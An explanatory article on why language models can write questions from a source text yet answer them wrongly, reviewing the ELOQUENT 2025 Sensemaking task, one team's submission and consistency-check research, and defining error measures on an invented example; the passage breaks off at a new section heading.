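# Why a Language Model Can Write a Question from a Text and Fail to Answer It

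## How language models write and answer questions about a text

Question generation is the task of writing questions from a text, as teachers do when they set a quiz on a chapter. Language models are used to draft such quizzes and to turn documents into large sets of questions and answers on which developers train and test other models. Often the same model also writes the answers, which can be much worse than the questions. Šindelář and Bojar (2025), in *Overview of the Sensemaking Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 Lab*, reported such a mismatch and suspected that the models were forming questions from shallow cues, roughly the surface features of a text as opposed to its meaning.

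### One network, two prompts

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the input and runs the network again. The user's initial text is called the prompt. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows how this process can answer questions. Suppose the prompt asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:". "Charles" should then get a high probability, and once the program has added it, "Darwin" should be the most probable next word.

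A model writes a question the same way, from a different prompt. In *Can LLMs Ask Good Questions?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, paragraphs from Wikipedia and the instruction "Generate [N] self-contained questions based on the following content". To get short answers, they used a second prompt that contained a question and could also include the paragraph as a supporting fact.

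When one model both writes a question and answers it, its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, are the same for both prompts. Jurafsky and Martin explain that prompting changes only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input. So a model that gets its own question wrong has neither lost nor gained any ability since writing it.

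An older system, described in *A Feasibility Study of Answer-Agnostic Question Generation for Education* (Dugan, Miltsakaki and colleagues, 2022), used a single small model trained to do three jobs: pick a possible answer out of a passage, write a question for that answer, and answer a question from the passage. A short prefix such as "generate question:" selects the job. In *Learning to Generate Question by Asking Question*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) call question generation and question answering dual problems. They define question generation as finding the most probable question given the passage and the answer, and question answering as finding the most probable answer given the passage and the question.

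### The terms, on a small example

The following passage is invented, and short enough to keep in mind:

> Vera Holt bought the mill from her brother in 1911. He had run it for nine years and sold it to pay a debt.

The question is "Who ran the mill before 1911?" and the right answer is her brother. The reader needs both sentences to work this out, because "He" in the second refers to the brother and the date of the sale is in the first. The tempting wrong answer is "Vera Holt", because hers is the only name in the passage, the answer to a "who" question is usually a name, and her name is in the same sentence as the date.

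The source text is the passage that a model or a person uses to write a question, and that anyone answering the question must use. A reference answer is the answer supplied with the question as correct, and a grader compares other answers against it. If the reference answer is wrong, the grader will mark correct answers wrong. For example, if the reference answer to the mill question is wrongly given as "Vera Holt", every student who understood the passage loses the mark.

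A question is well-formed if it is grammatical and readable as a question. For *Identifying Well-formed Natural Language Questions*, Faruqui and Das (2018) had crowdworkers label 25,100 queries, counting a query as well-formed if it was grammatical, explicitly asked something, and had no spelling errors. Under their guidelines, "what causes headaches during evenings" passes and "headache evenings?" fails. None of the conditions requires that an answer exist. The annotation guide in *A Lightweight Method to Generate Unanswerable Questions in English* (2023) more explicitly excludes whether a question makes sense, and "What sunscreen do bees use?" gets the top score for fluency.

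A question is answerable if the source text states or implies an answer, and a well-formed question may not be answerable. For example, "What was the brother's name?" is a well-formed question about the mill passage, but the passage does not give his name.

Fu, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *QGEval*, scored how well a question reads separately from whether the passage answers it. They collected 3,000 questions on 200 passages, with fourteen sets written by models and one by people. Three annotators rated each question from 1 to 3 on seven qualities. One passage mentions a Taoist text inscribed with the name of Töregene Khatun, the wife of Ögedei. A model wrote a question about "the Mongol ruler" whose name the text bore, which contradicts the passage because the name is that of a ruler's wife. The question got full marks for fluency and clarity but 1.33 for answerability.

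Such cases were a minority. Most questions scored 3 on nearly everything, so the averages across all the sets were 2.97 for fluency and 2.79 for answerability. The average was lower, at 2.59, for another of the seven qualities, whether the question fit the answer specified in the prompt. GPT-3.5, prompted without examples, had the highest fluency score of all fifteen sets and the lowest score for fitting the answer. GPT-4 scored far better on fitting the answer. These models are from 2023 or earlier, so the scores are dated, but they show that fluency is weak evidence of the other qualities.

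### Whether the question or the answer comes first

In answer-first generation, a system picks the answer before it writes the question. Dugan and colleagues' system goes through a passage sentence by sentence, extracts at most one candidate answer from each sentence, and then writes a question to match. On the mill passage, it might pick "her brother" and write "Who ran the mill before 1911?" Producing the reference answer takes no extra work because it was already in the input.

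A model can write a question that doesn't match its intended answer. In *Reverse Question Answering*, Balepur, Gu and colleagues (2024) told GPT-4 to write a question whose only possible answer was 488, and it asked for the sum of the first eight prime numbers, which is 77. Their test involved no source text, but the same mistake could happen with one. Given "her brother" as the answer, a model could write "Who bought the mill in 1911?" when someone else had bought it. The question would be well-formed and answerable, but its reference answer would be wrong, even though the model never tried to answer it.

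In question-first generation, a model writes the question before working out the answer. *S³-R1* (2026), which concerns training models to search and answer step by step, uses one prompt to generate only a new question from a set of documents and a second to check whether the documents answer it. *AccurateRAG* (2025) describes a toolkit for question-answering applications with a similar check, in which a model has to answer each generated question from its source passage and the toolkit discards questions that get no answer. This kind of filter catches "What was the brother's name?" but would probably keep "Who ran the mill before 1911?" with the answer "Vera Holt", since that question did get an answer. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025), which builds mathematics problems from web documents, has a model generate the answers afterwards and skips verification, reporting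 that early experiments went well enough without it.

Many systems generate the question and answer together, so the output format determines which comes first. Ushio, Alva-Manchego and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of LM-based Question and Answer Generation Methods*, trained models to produce pairs in the form "question: …, answer: …". The models generate tokens from left to right, so they finish the question before starting the answer. The baseline system of Šindelář and Bojar is an intermediate case. A program first selects a passage from the text, and the prompt then asks for a question about that passage, followed by five sample answers. The passage indicates roughly where the answer is, but the model still has to produce the answers after the question.

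On paper, the order ought not to matter. The probability of a question-answer pair given a text splits up either way:

P(question, answer | text) = P(answer | text) × P(question | answer, text)
= P(question | text) × P(answer | question, text)

If a model's probabilities were all consistent with one another, it would produce the same question-answer pairs, equally often, whether it started with the question or the answer. Training doesn't guarantee that consistency, and the hard step differs between the two orders. When the model starts with the answer, choosing one is easy because almost any phrase in the mill passage will do, but the model may then write a question that doesn't fit it. When the model starts with the question, writing one is easy because dozens of questions about the mill are acceptable, but the model must then find the one right answer.

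Ushio and colleagues found that whether answer-first systems made better training data depended on the underlying model. They trained a small question-answering model on each system's output and tested it on human-written questions, scoring it by word overlap with the correct answers (F1, out of 100). With BART, an answer-first version scored 54.3, while the version that wrote the question before the answer scored only 17.5. With T5, writing the question first scored slightly higher, at 53.7 against 52.0 for the better of the two answer-first versions. They suggest that T5's earlier training had included structured text of this kind and BART's had not. The test measures how useful the pairs are for training, which is only loosely related to how many of the answers are right.

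Even if a network writes the question first, one token at a time, it could already have the answer in some internal form. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for such planning in the Qwen-3 models, using prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" rather than "a", a model must already be planning to write "accountant". Of the five sizes whose internals they studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. Switching off the internal features that represented the coming word made correct uses of "an" less likely. They found much less planning over longer distances. When completing rhyming couplets, the models often represented a rhyming word early but seldom built the line towards it.

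Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, also used couplets, testing three model families with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the internal state at the line break. But replacing that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme redirected the ending in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others continued to rely on the last word of the first line.

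Neither study had models write questions, and both mention earlier work that found longer-range planning in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Hanna and Ameisen saw planning increase with model size, so the largest current models may well do more of it. But this is not enough evidence to assume that a model partway through writing "Who ran the mill" has already settled on the answer "her brother". A model can also choose the answer first in its written reasoning. *S³-R1* prompts the model to think carefully about the documents before it writes the question, and a model that settles on an answer during that thinking is working answer-first, even if it outputs only the question.

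### Answering from the text and answering from general knowledge

A model can also answer a question correctly without using the source text. If the text is a Wikipedia paragraph on a well-known subject, the general knowledge the model gained in training may be enough. Zhang and colleagues tested this by having a model answer generated questions with and without the paragraph. The answers were mostly satisfactory with the paragraph. Without it, about a quarter of the questions did not get a proper answer, which suggests that general knowledge was enough for most of the others. The fraction is approximate because the grader was a model, GPT-4o, whose ratings correlated fairly well with human ratings (0.76 on 300 answers). A correct answer to a question about a familiar topic is therefore weak evidence that the model got it from the text.

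In the opposite case, an answer is sensible in general but wrong as an answer from the text. Šindelář and Bojar required answers to come from the material, and they tested this by pairing some texts with unrelated questions. They paired a text about a Czech political party's election committee with a question about how genetically modified bacteria produce human insulin. GPT-4.1-nano replied that the text had no information on this. A fine-tuned Llama-3-8b fluently explained the process and mentioned *E. coli*, though none of this was in the text. Their materials also included a nineteenth-century flat-earth book, for which an answer faithful to the text may be false about the world.

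The mill passage avoids the difficulty because it is made up. No training data covers Vera Holt or her brother, so a model that answers "her brother" must have either taken the answer from the two sentences or guessed.

A language model can write a question about a passage and then answer it incorrectly, even though the passage is still in its prompt and the same network produces both the question and the answer. We expect whoever sets a question to know its answer, so a teacher who asked who ran the mill before 1911 and then incorrectly wrote "Vera Holt" in the answer key would seem not to have read the passage.

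## The 2025 exam task that reported good questions with poor answers

Šindelář and Bojar reached much the same view of language models after setting them an exam in 2025. The exam, Sensemaking, was a shared task, a research competition in which organisers give several teams the same data and compare their systems' output. It was part of ELOQUENT, a set of shared tasks for language models that runs each year at the CLEF conference.

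The organisers assumed that if a system can write questions that test the understanding of arbitrary material, it probably understands that material. The material has to be arbitrary because a system can write questions about a familiar kind of text by imitating questions it has seen about similar texts. The organisers then reported a mismatch between good questions and poor answers, which fits poorly with their assumption.

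### Teachers, Students and Evaluators

Sensemaking had three tracks. A Teacher system received a text in sections and wrote a quiz for each section, with reference answers if possible. A Student system received the text and the quiz questions and had to answer using only the text. An Evaluator system received a text, a question and an answer, and scored the answer from 0 to 100. Teams chose which tracks to enter, so the Student that answered a question was often not the system that had written it.

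The organisers collected seven kinds of material:

- fact-checks of Czech politicians' statements, from the Demagog.cz project
- a nineteenth-century flat-earth book
- a textbook on neural machine translation
- recordings of a university lecture by Bojar
- popular science and European Parliament speeches in German
- Ukrainian high-school biology textbooks
- an English world history textbook

They transcribed the recordings with speech recognition and used machine translation to put everything into English, and all the teams worked from the English versions. The source texts could therefore contain transcription or translation errors.

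Four teams took part, and two sent valid Teacher submissions. The team LLMinds used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14b and LLaMA-3.2-3b, and the team BarFoo used Mistral-7b (the number before the "b" is the model's size in billions of parameters). A third submission arrived late and contained a formatting marker instead of questions. For comparison, the organisers added the questions experts had written for some of the materials, and a baseline that used GPT-4.1-nano. They debugged the baseline on the test texts, which they acknowledge gave it an unfair advantage.

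These were small models even for 2025, and the organisers note that most teams used simple methods with little or no step-by-step reasoning before the output. Current models are far stronger, so the results are more useful for tracing where the observation came from than for judging what models do now.

### How the organisers ranked the questions

The organisers tried three ways of ranking the question sets, and none of them took the reference answers into account.

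One was a purely automatic score. A program cut the text into overlapping windows, and a small model turned each window and each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts on similar topics. For every question q and window w, the program computed the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. It kept the similarity only if it was above the 95th percentile for that window, added the window's median similarity, and set everything else to zero. If r(q, w) is the result, the three measures are:

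relevance = Σ r(q, w), over all questions and windows

coverage = −Σ m(w) log m(w), where m(w) is window w's share of the total relevance

diversity = Σ KL(p_q || p_q′), over all pairs of questions

Coverage is highest when the questions spread evenly over the text. In the formula for diversity, p_q is the distribution of question q's relevance over the windows, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The program then ranked the four question sets on each document, with 4 as the best rank. The average ranks ran from 2.47 to 2.50, about what random ranking would give. The organisers thought it very unlikely that the sets were really so alike.

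They also had GPT-4.1-mini compare the sets three at a time. They prompted it to play a university student preparing for an oral exam and to name the best and worst set on four criteria: how well the questions covered the material, how many different parts of it they required thinking about, how useful they were for learning it, and how useful they were for learning to reason about it. The best set scored 3, the middle one 2 and the worst 1. The organisers got almost the same results with Gemini-2.5-flash as the judge.

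Finally, they revised these ranks by hand for one document of each kind of material. They changed about half the ranks, mostly by one point, which is a large change on a three-point scale. The table shows the lowest and highest average rank across the four criteria.

| Question set | Ranked by GPT-4.1-mini | After manual revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano baseline | 2.48–2.83 | 2.36–2.58 |
| Expert-made questions | 2.08–2.19 | 1.62–2.00 |
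| DeepSeek plus LLaMA (LLMinds) | 1.72–1.86 | 2.25–2.40 |
| Mistral-7b (BarFoo) | 1.36–1.83 | 1.40–1.50 |

After the revision, the LLMinds questions ranked above the experts' on every criterion. (The organisers' discussion gives a range of 2.1 to 2.5 for LLMinds, which is wider than the range of averages in their table.) BarFoo's questions did badly mainly because many of its quizzes were about a different part of the text. The organisers suspect that BarFoo joined several sections together and then did not sort the questions.

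The revised ranks cover only about seven documents, and the organisers found the sets so varied that they were difficult to compare. More importantly, a rank only compares sets with each other, so a set with an average of 2.4 was usually competitive with two others but could still contain unanswerable or confused questions. The organisers noticed that some systems had asked for the author or title of the document, which they attributed to a misunderstanding of the task. Their judgement that the generated questions were acceptable overall therefore means roughly that the questions seemed no worse than the textbook's to someone skimming them, which is still a respectable result for models of this size.

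### The remark about the reference answers

There is much less evidence about the answers. Šindelář and Bojar report from browsing the data that the systems that attempted reference answers "generally provided very low-quality ones". They say they are giving no further details, and they don't count the wrong answers or list the systems that gave them. They found the mismatch surprising and suggest that the models are "probably using some shallow cues". In their conclusions, they write that the models seem to make up questions in a way "detached from the actual content". Even if this explanation is wrong, the answers could still be poor.

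A "low-quality" answer could be false, true but incomplete, or correct but in a form that no grader could use. Later in their paper, the organisers describe LLMinds' reference answers, whose fault was mostly one of form. The system returned the same small, unedited excerpt of the source text from which it had made the question. The excerpt almost always contained the information that the question asked for, but did not pick it out. The equivalent for "Who ran the mill before 1911?" would be to put "Vera Holt bought the mill from her brother in 1911" in the answer key. That is a bad reference answer because it doesn't single out the brother, whereas "Vera Holt" would be a false one.

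The baseline's prompt created another risk by asking GPT-4.1-nano for five distinct sample answers that showed "a mix of reasoning, inference, and interpretation". The model could reword an answer if it could not find five. Many factual questions have only one right answer, so a model that tries to produce five distinct ones will either repeat itself or add errors.

The Evaluator systems rated the reference answers out of 100. The average was 87 for the answers that came with the original materials, 71 for BarFoo's, 70 for LLMinds' and 64 for the baseline's. The models' answers scored below the human ones, but most people would not call their scores very low. These ratings deserve little trust, because the Evaluators also gave fairly high marks to answers that the organisers had deliberately paired with the wrong question. The organisers conclude that the ratings are generally unreliable.

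The table of these ratings also seems to contain a mistake. It lists the baseline's scores as 73 as a Student and 64 as a Teacher, but the organisers write that its Teacher answers got the higher ratings. The table and the discussion disagree about LLMinds in the same way. Swapping the two numbers in each of those rows would make the table match everything the organisers write about these figures. If the numbers were swapped, the Evaluators preferred the reference answers that GPT-4.1-nano wrote for its own questions to the answers it gave as a Student, which is unexpected given the remark about low quality.

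### The Student scores as indirect evidence

Another way to look for bad reference answers is to check the Student systems' scores, since bad reference answers would lower the scores of even good Students.

The organisers scored the Students with ROUGE-L recall, which measures word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both answers, ignoring any other words in between, and divides its length by the length of the reference answer:

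ROUGE-L recall = words in the longest common subsequence / words in the reference answer

Suppose the reference answer to the mill question is "Her brother ran the mill". A Student that answers "Vera Holt's brother" is right but scores only 20 out of 100, because its answer contains one of the reference's five words. The wrong answer "Vera Holt ran the mill" contains three of them and scores 60. Such errors may partly cancel out over many questions, but the score is clearly rough.

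All three Student systems scored higher on the expert-made questions than on the full set. LLMinds' Student, which combined Llama-2-7b with a small DeepSeek model, averaged 40 on the expert-made questions and 25 on the full set. The GPT-4.1-nano baseline averaged 57 and 49. TeamUTK's Llama-3-8b left most questions unanswered and averaged 4 and 2. To explain the gap, Šindelář and Bojar suggest that the Teachers' questions were harder to answer from the text, that the questions were bad, or that their reference answers were bad. Only the last explanation would support the remark about low-quality answers, but the scores are consistent with all three.

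Using excerpts as reference answers could by itself produce much of the gap. If the reference answer is the ten-word excerpt "Vera Holt bought the mill from her brother in 1911", the correct answer "her brother" scores 20, and so does the incorrect answer "Vera Holt". Any short answer will score badly against a long excerpt, however well the Student understood the passage.

The expert-made set also had an advantage because a program, rather than experts, had assembled some of its questions from the fact-checking database. One type listed up to five statements by the same politician and asked which one a given fact-check was about and whether that statement was true. The reference answer to one question was "TRUE, SECTION C". LLMinds' Student answered "FALSE, SECTION C", which gets the verdict wrong but scores 67 because two of the three words match. It averaged 71 on questions of this type.

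The opposite happened with the German popular science and speeches, for which the questions came from an earlier study. The baseline averaged only 8 on ROUGE-L, but when an organiser checked a set of its answers on this material by hand, they averaged 4.38 out of 5 for correctness, the baseline's best result on any material. Since ROUGE-L can be this inaccurate, a gap of 8 or 15 points between two differently composed sets of questions is very weak evidence about reference answers.

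The manual check is more informative, although it was brief and covered only one set of questions for each material except world history. On the same scale from 1 to 5, correctness averaged 3.35 for the baseline, 2.78 for LLMinds and 2.00 for Llama-3-8b. Answering from these texts was difficult even for systems that only had to answer questions. This makes poor reference answers less surprising than the organisers found them, since a Teacher that must answer its own questions is also performing the Student's task.

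GPT-4.1-nano served as both Teacher and Student, and presumably answered many questions it had written. The organisers did not report a separate score for those questions, which would have come closest to showing whether a model can answer its own questions.

The organisers looked directly for shallow cues in the fact-checking questions. Where a question had several candidate statements, they measured how much vocabulary each one shared with the fact-check. When the right statement had at least 1.5 times the overlap of any wrong one, the Students chose it 83% of the time, compared with 44% otherwise. The organisers suggest that the Students may have been matching names and terms, but concede that the two groups of questions may also have differed in meaning.

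The organisers then checked whether the systems got the verdict right. Some of the fact-checks contained the words "as true" or "as untrue", which in this data always matched the verdict. The Students were right in 58% of these cases and in 41% of the others, a smaller difference than the organisers expected. A system that relied on surface wording should have done very well when given such a phrase, so this result does not fit easily with the earlier one. Both results concern how the Students answered questions, and the organisers made no similar measurement of how the Teachers wrote them.

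### Inside one team's submission

*Team LLMinds Submission for ELOQUENT Sensemaking Task* (Sajdoková, Macek and colleagues, 2025) describes the LLMinds system and prints some of its output. Bojar also co-wrote this paper, and the Teacher examples it prints come from Bojar's lecture on evaluating machine translation.

The team built two versions of its Teacher. In the simpler version, the team gave a small model the document and prompted it for one question, changing the random seed on each run to vary the questions. Long documents did not fit in memory, so the team kept only the last 16,384 characters of each, or about 2,700 English words, which meant that no question could be about the beginning of a long text.

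The team's primary submission used a more elaborate version with LLaMA 7B. It split long documents into overlapping chunks instead of cutting them off. The model wrote five candidate questions for each piece of text. The program then prompted the same model to judge whether the text was enough to answer each question completely and accurately, and discarded the question if the reply was "No". This check didn't require the model to answer the question, so a question could pass even if the model would have answered it wrong.

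The program sorted the remaining questions by diversity, meaning how few words they shared with one another, and then by what the team called context relevance, the percentage of a question's meaningful words that also appear in the text. On the mill passage, "Who bought the mill in 1911?" would score 100%, because "bought", "mill" and "1911" all appear in it. "Who ran the mill before 1911?" would score lower, because the passage has "run" and not "ran", though this question better tests whether someone has understood the passage. The program sorted by context relevance last, so its effect may have been small. But where LLMinds' questions stick closely to the wording of the text, some of that comes from the team's design rather than from how the model read the text.

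Sajdoková and colleagues print four questions with their reference answers, all from one slide of the lecture. The lecturer explains that "to fix this fundamental problem" one can evaluate coarser units than exact word forms, namely lemmas (dictionary forms, such as "run" for "ran"). The model's question about this asks which units can replace exact word forms "for evaluating a fundamental problem". The question is well-formed and uses almost only the lecturer's words, but it garbles the meaning, since the lecturer was evaluating translations in order to fix a problem. The reference answer is the lecturer's sentence, which includes the right answer, so in this example the question is worse than the answer.

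Another question asks for "an alternative metric" for measuring how similar machine translations are to human-written texts. The reference answer is again a sentence from the lecture. It begins "That's something which is equally simple to the BLEU score calculation" and then explains why the metric should be popular. BLEU is the best-known score for machine translation. The alternative's name does not appear in the sentence, because "That's" refers to something the lecturer said earlier. An answer giving just the name of the right metric would share no words with this reference answer, and a grader who had only the answer key could not tell whether it was right.

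The other two pairs are better. One question is what can replace "longer sequences" when evaluating translations, and the answer is characters, as in the metric chrF3. The transcript has "chrF3 or chrF3", probably because the speech recognition turned two different names into one. chrF3 may also be the metric missing from the previous answer. If so, a slightly longer excerpt might have been enough. The last question is what happens to the evaluation when the reference translations are corrected versions of the machine's own output. The excerpt opens with a sentence about something else but then answers the question fully.

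Three of the four reference answers contain what the question asked for, which fits the organisers' comment about the excerpts, and only one fails outright. The questions have faults as well. Four examples from a single slide are limited evidence, but they look more like the work of a small model that stays close to the text and handles it clumsily in both questions and answers than like good questions with poor answers.

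The two papers also differ on which models wrote the questions. Sajdoková and colleagues name LLaMA 7B as the model behind the primary submission and the printed examples, while Šindelář and Bojar attribute the questions they ranked to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14b and LLaMA-3.2-3b. Sajdoková's team lists those two models among its other runs. The organisers may have ranked questions from one version of the system while the printed examples came from another, in which case the examples would not illustrate the questions that ranked so well.

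Sajdoková and colleagues also don't explain how the system made its reference answers, so it is unclear whether a model ever tried to answer its own questions. The organisers write that each excerpt was the basis for its question. If so, the system chose the answer before writing the question, and no model ever tried to answer anything. But the team also describes an optional version of the answerability check, in which the model selects the passage that best supports an answer to a question it has already written. If the reference answers came from that step, the model did look for the answer to its own question and failed to find it when it chose the sentence that begins "That's something".

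### The quiz tasks before and after

Sensemaking grew out of the previous year's ELOQUENT task, the Topical Quiz, in which systems wrote quizzes about a topic, answered them and scored the answers. Karlgren and Talman (2024), in *ELOQUENT 2024*, report a similar contrast in milder terms. The quizzes were of varying quality but "mostly quite acceptable", while the responses were "somewhat more varied". Instead of answering, some systems just repeated the questions, and others got stuck in a loop or summarised the whole set of questions. These are failures to carry out the task, so they don't show whether the system understood the subject. Although 27 teams had registered, only three submitted quizzes and two submitted responses, so Karlgren and Talman draw no systematic conclusions.

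The paper does include a case in which a model failed its own question. A system using Mistral asked which major rules had changed in the NBA "this season", then answered that the league had introduced a bubble for the playoffs and abolished the All-Star Game. The bubble dates from 2020. Mistral rated its own answer 7 out of 10, and GPT-4o rated it 4. But there was no source text, so the example has little bearing on questions about a passage the model is given. Anyone can ask what changed this season without knowing the answer, and a model whose training data ends before the season starts has no way to find out.

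Sensemaking's successor, ELOQUENT's *Topical PISA Quiz Task*, is much closer to real exam writing. It ran in 2026 in partnership with the OECD, which runs the PISA tests of 15-year-olds' reading, mathematics and science. Systems receive a text and write questions with answers for students aged 10 to 15, and PISA test developers grade the results. This is a much better evaluation than the organisers' quick look through the data.

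The baseline prompt that ELOQUENT supplied to the teams is also much stricter about answers than anything in Sensemaking. The model must analyse the text and plan its questions before writing them. Each question must have four options and one clearly best answer, and the model must copy out the exact sentences that support that answer. The correct option itself should not be a phrase taken straight from the text. Under these rules, LLMinds' excerpts would have been acceptable only as supporting quotations.

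ELOQUENT scheduled its workshop on the 2026 tasks for 21 to 24 September in Jena, but the task page has no results. The grading criteria on that page include clarity, difficulty, variety, and how well each question matches the text. They do not include whether the answer key is correct, so even expert grades might not show how often a system writes a good question but marks the wrong answer as right.

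## What counts as failing to answer one's own question

Suppose a model writes a question q and a reference answer a1 from a source text T. Later, the same model receives T and q in a new prompt and writes a second answer, a2. The new prompt must leave out a1 so that the model can't copy it. To measure how often the model writes a good question and then gets it wrong, an evaluator must judge separately whether q is answerable from T, whether a1 is right, and whether a2 is right. An answer is right if it is correct according to T. If T contains no answer, the right response is to say so.

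A generation-answering inconsistency occurs when a model writes an answerable question q but answers it wrongly from T. The wrong answer can be a1, a2 or both. Šindelář and Bojar commented only on reference answers (a1), and concluded from them that models could derive questions from a text and "still be unable to answer them". A bad a1 alone does not show that, because the same model might answer the question correctly when answering is its only task.

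### The cases on the mill passage

The table shows how the three judgements apply to the mill passage, in which Vera Holt's brother runs the mill until she buys it in 1911. "Tom" is an invented name.

| Question (q) | Reference answer (a1) | Fresh answer (a2) | Do a1 and a2 agree? | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the mill before 1911? | Her brother | Her brother | Yes | Nothing |
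| Who ran the mill before 1911? | Vera Holt | Her brother | No | a1 |
| Who ran the mill before 1911? | Her brother | Vera Holt | No | a2 |
| Who ran the mill before 1911? | Vera Holt | Vera Holt | Yes | a1 and a2 |
| Who ran the mill before 1911? | Vera Holt | The text doesn't say | No | a1 and a2 |
| What was the brother's name? | Tom | The text doesn't say | No | q and a1 |
| What was the brother's name? | Tom | Tom | Yes | q, a1 and a2 |

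If the model asks who ran the mill and gets at least one answer wrong, that is a generation-answering inconsistency. Asking for the brother's name is also a failure, but the failure occurs when the model writes the question, before it tries to answer.

A teacher using the questions in a quiz should throw out an unanswerable question and correct a wrong reference answer. A wrong fresh answer does the quiz no harm, but it is better evidence about the model than a wrong reference answer, because the model only had to answer the question. A disagreement between two answers is only a sign that something has probably gone wrong.

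*ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists faults in generated questions and separates questions that ask for information the passage lacks, questions that contradict the passage, and questions that don't match the supplied answer. It counts a mismatch with the answer as a fault in the question, which makes sense if the system chose the answer first. If the system wrote the question first, the question is good and the answer is wrong. The finished quiz looks the same either way, so an evaluator needs to know which came first before attributing the mismatch to the model's answering.

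Balepur and colleagues gave models an answer and asked for a matching question. They similarly checked whether the given answer fitted the question, whether the model's fresh answer fitted it, and whether the two answers were equivalent. In 91% of cases, either everything was right, only the question was wrong, only the fresh answer was wrong, or both were wrong and the answers differed. They attributed the remaining cases to grading errors and faulty questions, and left them out of the analysis.

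That scheme doesn't account for two identical wrong answers. This probably mattered little in the experiment, because the intended answer came from outside the model, which would have had to make a mistake that happened to match it. When a model works out both answers from the same text, it may well give the same wrong answer, "Vera Holt", both times.

### Why disagreement proves an error and agreement does not

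Suppose q has exactly one right answer, c. If a1 and a2 are both right, both equal c and so they equal each other. It follows that if they differ, at least one is wrong:

a1 ≠ a2 ⇒ a1 ≠ c or a2 ≠ c

The evaluator can apply this without knowing c or even reading T. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) uses the same reasoning for tasks in which nobody can check the answers directly. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give the team at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives less, at least one forecast is wrong, but the evaluator can't tell which.

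Two matching answers aren't necessarily correct, because both may be the same mistake. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* that a model could place every country at the North Pole and give each an area of one square metre without contradicting itself.

Models also repeat more ordinary mistakes often enough to matter. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on trivia and science questions without a source text and sampled 15 more answers whenever a model was wrong. It defines an error as self-consistent if all 15 meant the same as the original wrong answer. Larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller ones did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. A detector based on disagreement among samples did roughly as well as chance on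 the self-consistent errors, and sometimes worse.

Asking a different model may be a better check than asking the same model again. Qwen2.5-14B kept repeating a wrong answer to some questions, and Llama-3.1-70B kept repeating the same wrong answer to only 9.6% of them.

A model that agrees with itself more often is not necessarily more accurate. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something to a specification and then check or solve it. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct, and then had to answer it. The more self-consistent models reproduced more medical mistakes from a physician-validated set, even after adjusting statistically for medical knowledge. The correlation covers only ten models, and within a single model, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes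 on it. Some of the apparent consistency may also be a tendency to say yes.

On multiple-choice questions, some agreement is luck. With four options, two random guesses match a quarter of the time. Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for this:

adjusted agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, 70% agreement on four-option questions becomes (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60.

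### The error measures and a worked example

Let N be the number of answerable questions a model has written. The main measures are:

E1 = answerable questions with a wrong a1 / N

E2 = answerable questions with a wrong a2 / N

E12 = answerable questions with both answers wrong / N

D = E2 − H

H is the same model's error rate on answerable human-written questions about the same texts, using the same prompt as for a2.

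In an invented example, a model writes 100 questions, of which 80 are answerable. For these 80, a1 is wrong 24 times. The fresh answer a2 is right for 15 of those 24 and wrong for 8 of the other 56.

| | a2 right | a2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 right | 48 | 8 | 56 |
| a1 wrong | 15 | 9 | 24 |
| Total | 63 | 17 | 80 |

So E1 is 24/80, or 30%, E2 is 17/80, or about 21%, and E12 is 9/80, or about 11%. E1 matters to a teacher who wants to use the quiz, because 30% of the usable questions have a wrong answer in the key. But 30% overstates how often the model is unable to answer, because it gets 15 of those 24 questions right on the second attempt. If errors in the two answers were independent, both answers would be wrong on about five of the 80 questions (0.30 × 0.21 ≈ 6%). Nine would suggest that some questions are harder for the model than others.

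A round trip consists of writing a question, answering it afresh and comparing the new answer with the original. In the example, it would find at least 23 disagreements, and 32 if the two answers also differed in all nine cases where both were wrong. Discarding these would leave the 48 good pairs and up to nine bad ones, so at least 84% of the remaining reference answers would be right, compared with 70% before. Agreement is therefore decent evidence in this example that a reference answer is right, though it doesn't prove that any particular one is.

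The error rate also depends on which questions are included. An evaluator who included the 20 unanswerable questions and counted all their reference answers as wrong would report 44% instead of 30%.

Separate totals for questions and answers aren't enough to calculate E1. In *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025), a manual check of 75 questions written by Llama-3-8B found that 83% used only information from the document and 75% had a correct answer. If the 83% are counted as answerable, E1 could be from about 10% to 31%, depending on how many of those questions had a correct answer.

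D shows whether a model has special trouble with its own questions. If H in the invented example were 20%, D would be about one percentage point, and the model would just be poor at answering questions about these texts. If H were 5%, D would be about 16 points and would need an explanation, possibly just that the model writes harder questions than people do. D can be negative if the model writes easier ones.

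The evaluator should remove unanswerable questions from both sets before comparing them. *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that generated questions scored lower on answerability than human-written ones, a difference that would inflate D if the unanswerable questions were left in.

### Hallucination and other kinds of inconsistency

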